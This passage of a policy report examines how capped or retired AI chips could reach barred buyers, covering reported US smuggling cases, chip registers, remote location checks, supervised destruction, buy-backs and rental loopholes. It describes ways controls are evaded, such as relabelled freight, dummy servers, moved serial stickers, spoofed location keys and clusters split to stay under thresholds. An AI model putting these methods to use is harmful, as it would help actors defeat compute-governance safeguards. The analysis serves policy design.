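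Old chips can perform much worse in practice than their listed speeds suggest. Cao and colleagues' figures imply that 128 V100s running a language model with 70 billion parameters produced about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) a second, while eight H100s produced about 19,000. On an average electricity grid, second-hand systems running that model could cause more than 40 times the emissions per token of current hardware, and about four times with a model of 8 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues concluded that used chips make financial sense only where electricity is cheap, but a government that could not buy newer chips might accept the higher cost.

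Their cluster only ran models that were already trained. Each chip handled one part of the model and passed a small result to the next, so slow connections were enough. A buyer who wanted to train a large model would need fast connections as well as the chips.

### Chips that reached barred buyers

Most of the documented cases involve American export rules, which required a licence to send these chips to China. Several of the figures below are allegations that no court has yet tested:

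- The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people over 400 A100s, which went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further shipments, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.
- A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At about $32,000 each, roughly the price of a new H100 in 2024, that would be about 5,000 chips.
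- Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had charged him and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).
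- Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). With the usual eight chips in each, that would be 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents.
- US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

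The American rules also changed during this period. On the day the Justice Department revealed the Houston case, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China (The Wire China, 2026). The smuggling was still illegal, because the sellers had no licence when they shipped the chips.

These cases are weak evidence about used chips, because most of the equipment was probably new. The B300 had been on sale for only about a year when the Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges. In another case, the defendants allegedly ordered 232 servers worth $61.8 million directly from a manufacturer, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The 400 A100s are the most likely to have been second-hand, since Nvidia had introduced that model four years earlier, but the Justice Department did not say whether they were new or used.

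Smugglers have good reason to prefer new chips, which provide much more computing power for each server that has to cross a border. One server with eight B300s is about as fast as eight servers with eight A100s each. But a cap could make old chips more attractive by putting many more of them on the market at low prices.

Used chips may also be easier to buy without attracting attention. The server maker put the order for the 232 servers on hold and refunded the buyer after employees of the chip supplier, probably Nvidia, became suspicious. A private sale between two companies need not involve either manufacturer. Nvidia's spokesman told The Verge that even small sales of older products on the secondary market face strict scrutiny, and that the company does not support or repair restricted products, according to a copy of the article on techyes. It is unclear who would scrutinise a private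 sale, but a refusal to repair would make smuggled chips harder to keep running.

CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips obtained there to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### Registers and location checks

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each country to register its AI chips within 120 days. The register would list the location, model, quantity, network links and any available serial numbers for every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Each country would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve each transfer.

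With a register, inspectors could tell that a chip was missing but not where it had gone. They could also be tricked into believing that a missing chip was still there. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the staff had been shown dummy units after the real servers had gone to China. EconoTimes reports that the indictment also describes a recording from that December in which Sun and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the day before a government inspection. Inspectors could make such fraud harder by switching on the servers, reading each chip's identity electronically and testing its speed.

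The register would also be incomplete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of the eight proposals they reviewed include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

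Old chips could also escape the register because the draft exempts small groups of chips. It leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 cost about $500,000. Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s have a combined speed of 16.2 H100-equivalents, but a similar cluster would cost only about $22,000 today. The draft's limit on memory is stricter and would allow 80 of these V100s without monitoring, which would cost $4,800 at $60 each. Those 80 would be much slower than 16 H100s for most work, but the price of new H100s is still a poor guide to who could afford to reach the limit.

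Inspectors need access to every building where they count chips or install cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote check, in which a chip exchanges messages with servers in known places and the response times show roughly where it is. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, so someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Remote location checks would work best on new chips with this feature built in. Older chips would need a second processor that is protected from tampering. The older chips, which a cap pushes onto the market first, are therefore the hardest to track this way.

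### Destroying or buying the old chips

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision and sell parts from them only with permission. If a cap used the same rule, a chip in a warehouse would still count toward it, so owners who wanted to install new chips soon would have a reason to get the old ones destroyed quickly.

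Supervised destruction is the surest way to keep an old chip from an uncapped actor, if inspectors check what is being destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could present a dummy or a cheaper model and sell the real chip. Inspectors would also need to check the memory, which is valuable on its own.

Destroying old chips wastes hardware that universities and hospitals could use for work the agreement allowed. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips, which would give other countries more time to respond if somebody broke the agreement. They thought inspectors could monitor the chips well enough that the extra time did not clearly justify destroying them.

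A government could make destruction more acceptable by buying the old chips. At the prices in the table, 20,000 A100s would cost $38 million to $116 million, compared with about $1.5 billion for 20,000 new B200s. A buy-back would add 3 to 8 percent to the cost of replacement.

The market price might not be enough, because a barred buyer could offer more. A guaranteed price above the market would encourage owners to retire chips earlier, but it would also pay some of them for chips they would have scrapped anyway. The US government might have to pay in any case, because Scher and colleagues suggest it could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation.

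### Sales inside and outside an agreement

When a NATO country gave a tank to an ally already at its CFE limit, the ally had to destroy one of its own instead. A chip agreement could work the same way. If a country at its limit received 20,000 A100s and had to destroy 20,000 V100s, it would lose about 2,500 H100-equivalents in V100s but still have a net gain of about 3,800. If the recipient had enough unused room under its limit, nobody would have to destroy anything.

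The rule works only if the recipient has a limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally allow sales between members of the agreement and ban sales to anyone else. Without that ban, a capped country could send its old chips abroad, much as the Soviet Union sent surplus tanks east of the Urals, where the other parties had no right to inspect them. The ban would be much harder to enforce for chips than for tanks, because chips are small enough to travel as ordinary freight. In the Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company and that the paperwork described the goods as generic computer parts.

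Hiding a large number of working chips is harder, and old ones are somewhat easier to find because they use more power for the same amount of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts. If A100s need a similar share of power for cooling and other equipment, 20,000 of them would use about 11 megawatts, so satellites could probably find them if they were all in one place. An owner could avoid detection by dividing them among several buildings.

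American export rules already cover used chips, however many times they have been resold, but officials may not know who owns them by then. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

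### Using chips without moving them

The comparison with tanks fails most clearly for remote access. A Soviet tank beyond the Urals had to return before it could fight in Europe, but a company can rent chips in another country and use them the same day. An actor not subject to the cap therefore doesn't need to buy or smuggle retired chips if it can find somebody to rent them from.

An owner subject to a cap could also get around it by renting chips remotely. It could sell 20,000 A100s to a company in a country outside the agreement, replace them with newer chips and then rent the A100s back. It would still own 100,000 chips but could use 120,000. To prevent this, an agreement would have to count the chips each party uses as well as those it owns.

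The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people in countries outside the agreement rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. It mentions a complete ban on such rentals as a stricter option. Neither approach would give inspectors access to chips in a country that had not joined.

The November 2026 rule treats large rentals to Chinese companies much like exports, with a threshold equal to about 2,400 A100s. The rule still applies if a data centre starts renting to such companies after receiving the chips, and Morrison Foerster notes that whoever holds the chips then must comply, even if they had no part in the original sale. Chinese companies could still rent all 20,000 A100s without a licence if the chips were spread over nine data centres that did not share work. The chips would then be much less useful for training one large model, but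 they could still run many copies of a smaller one.
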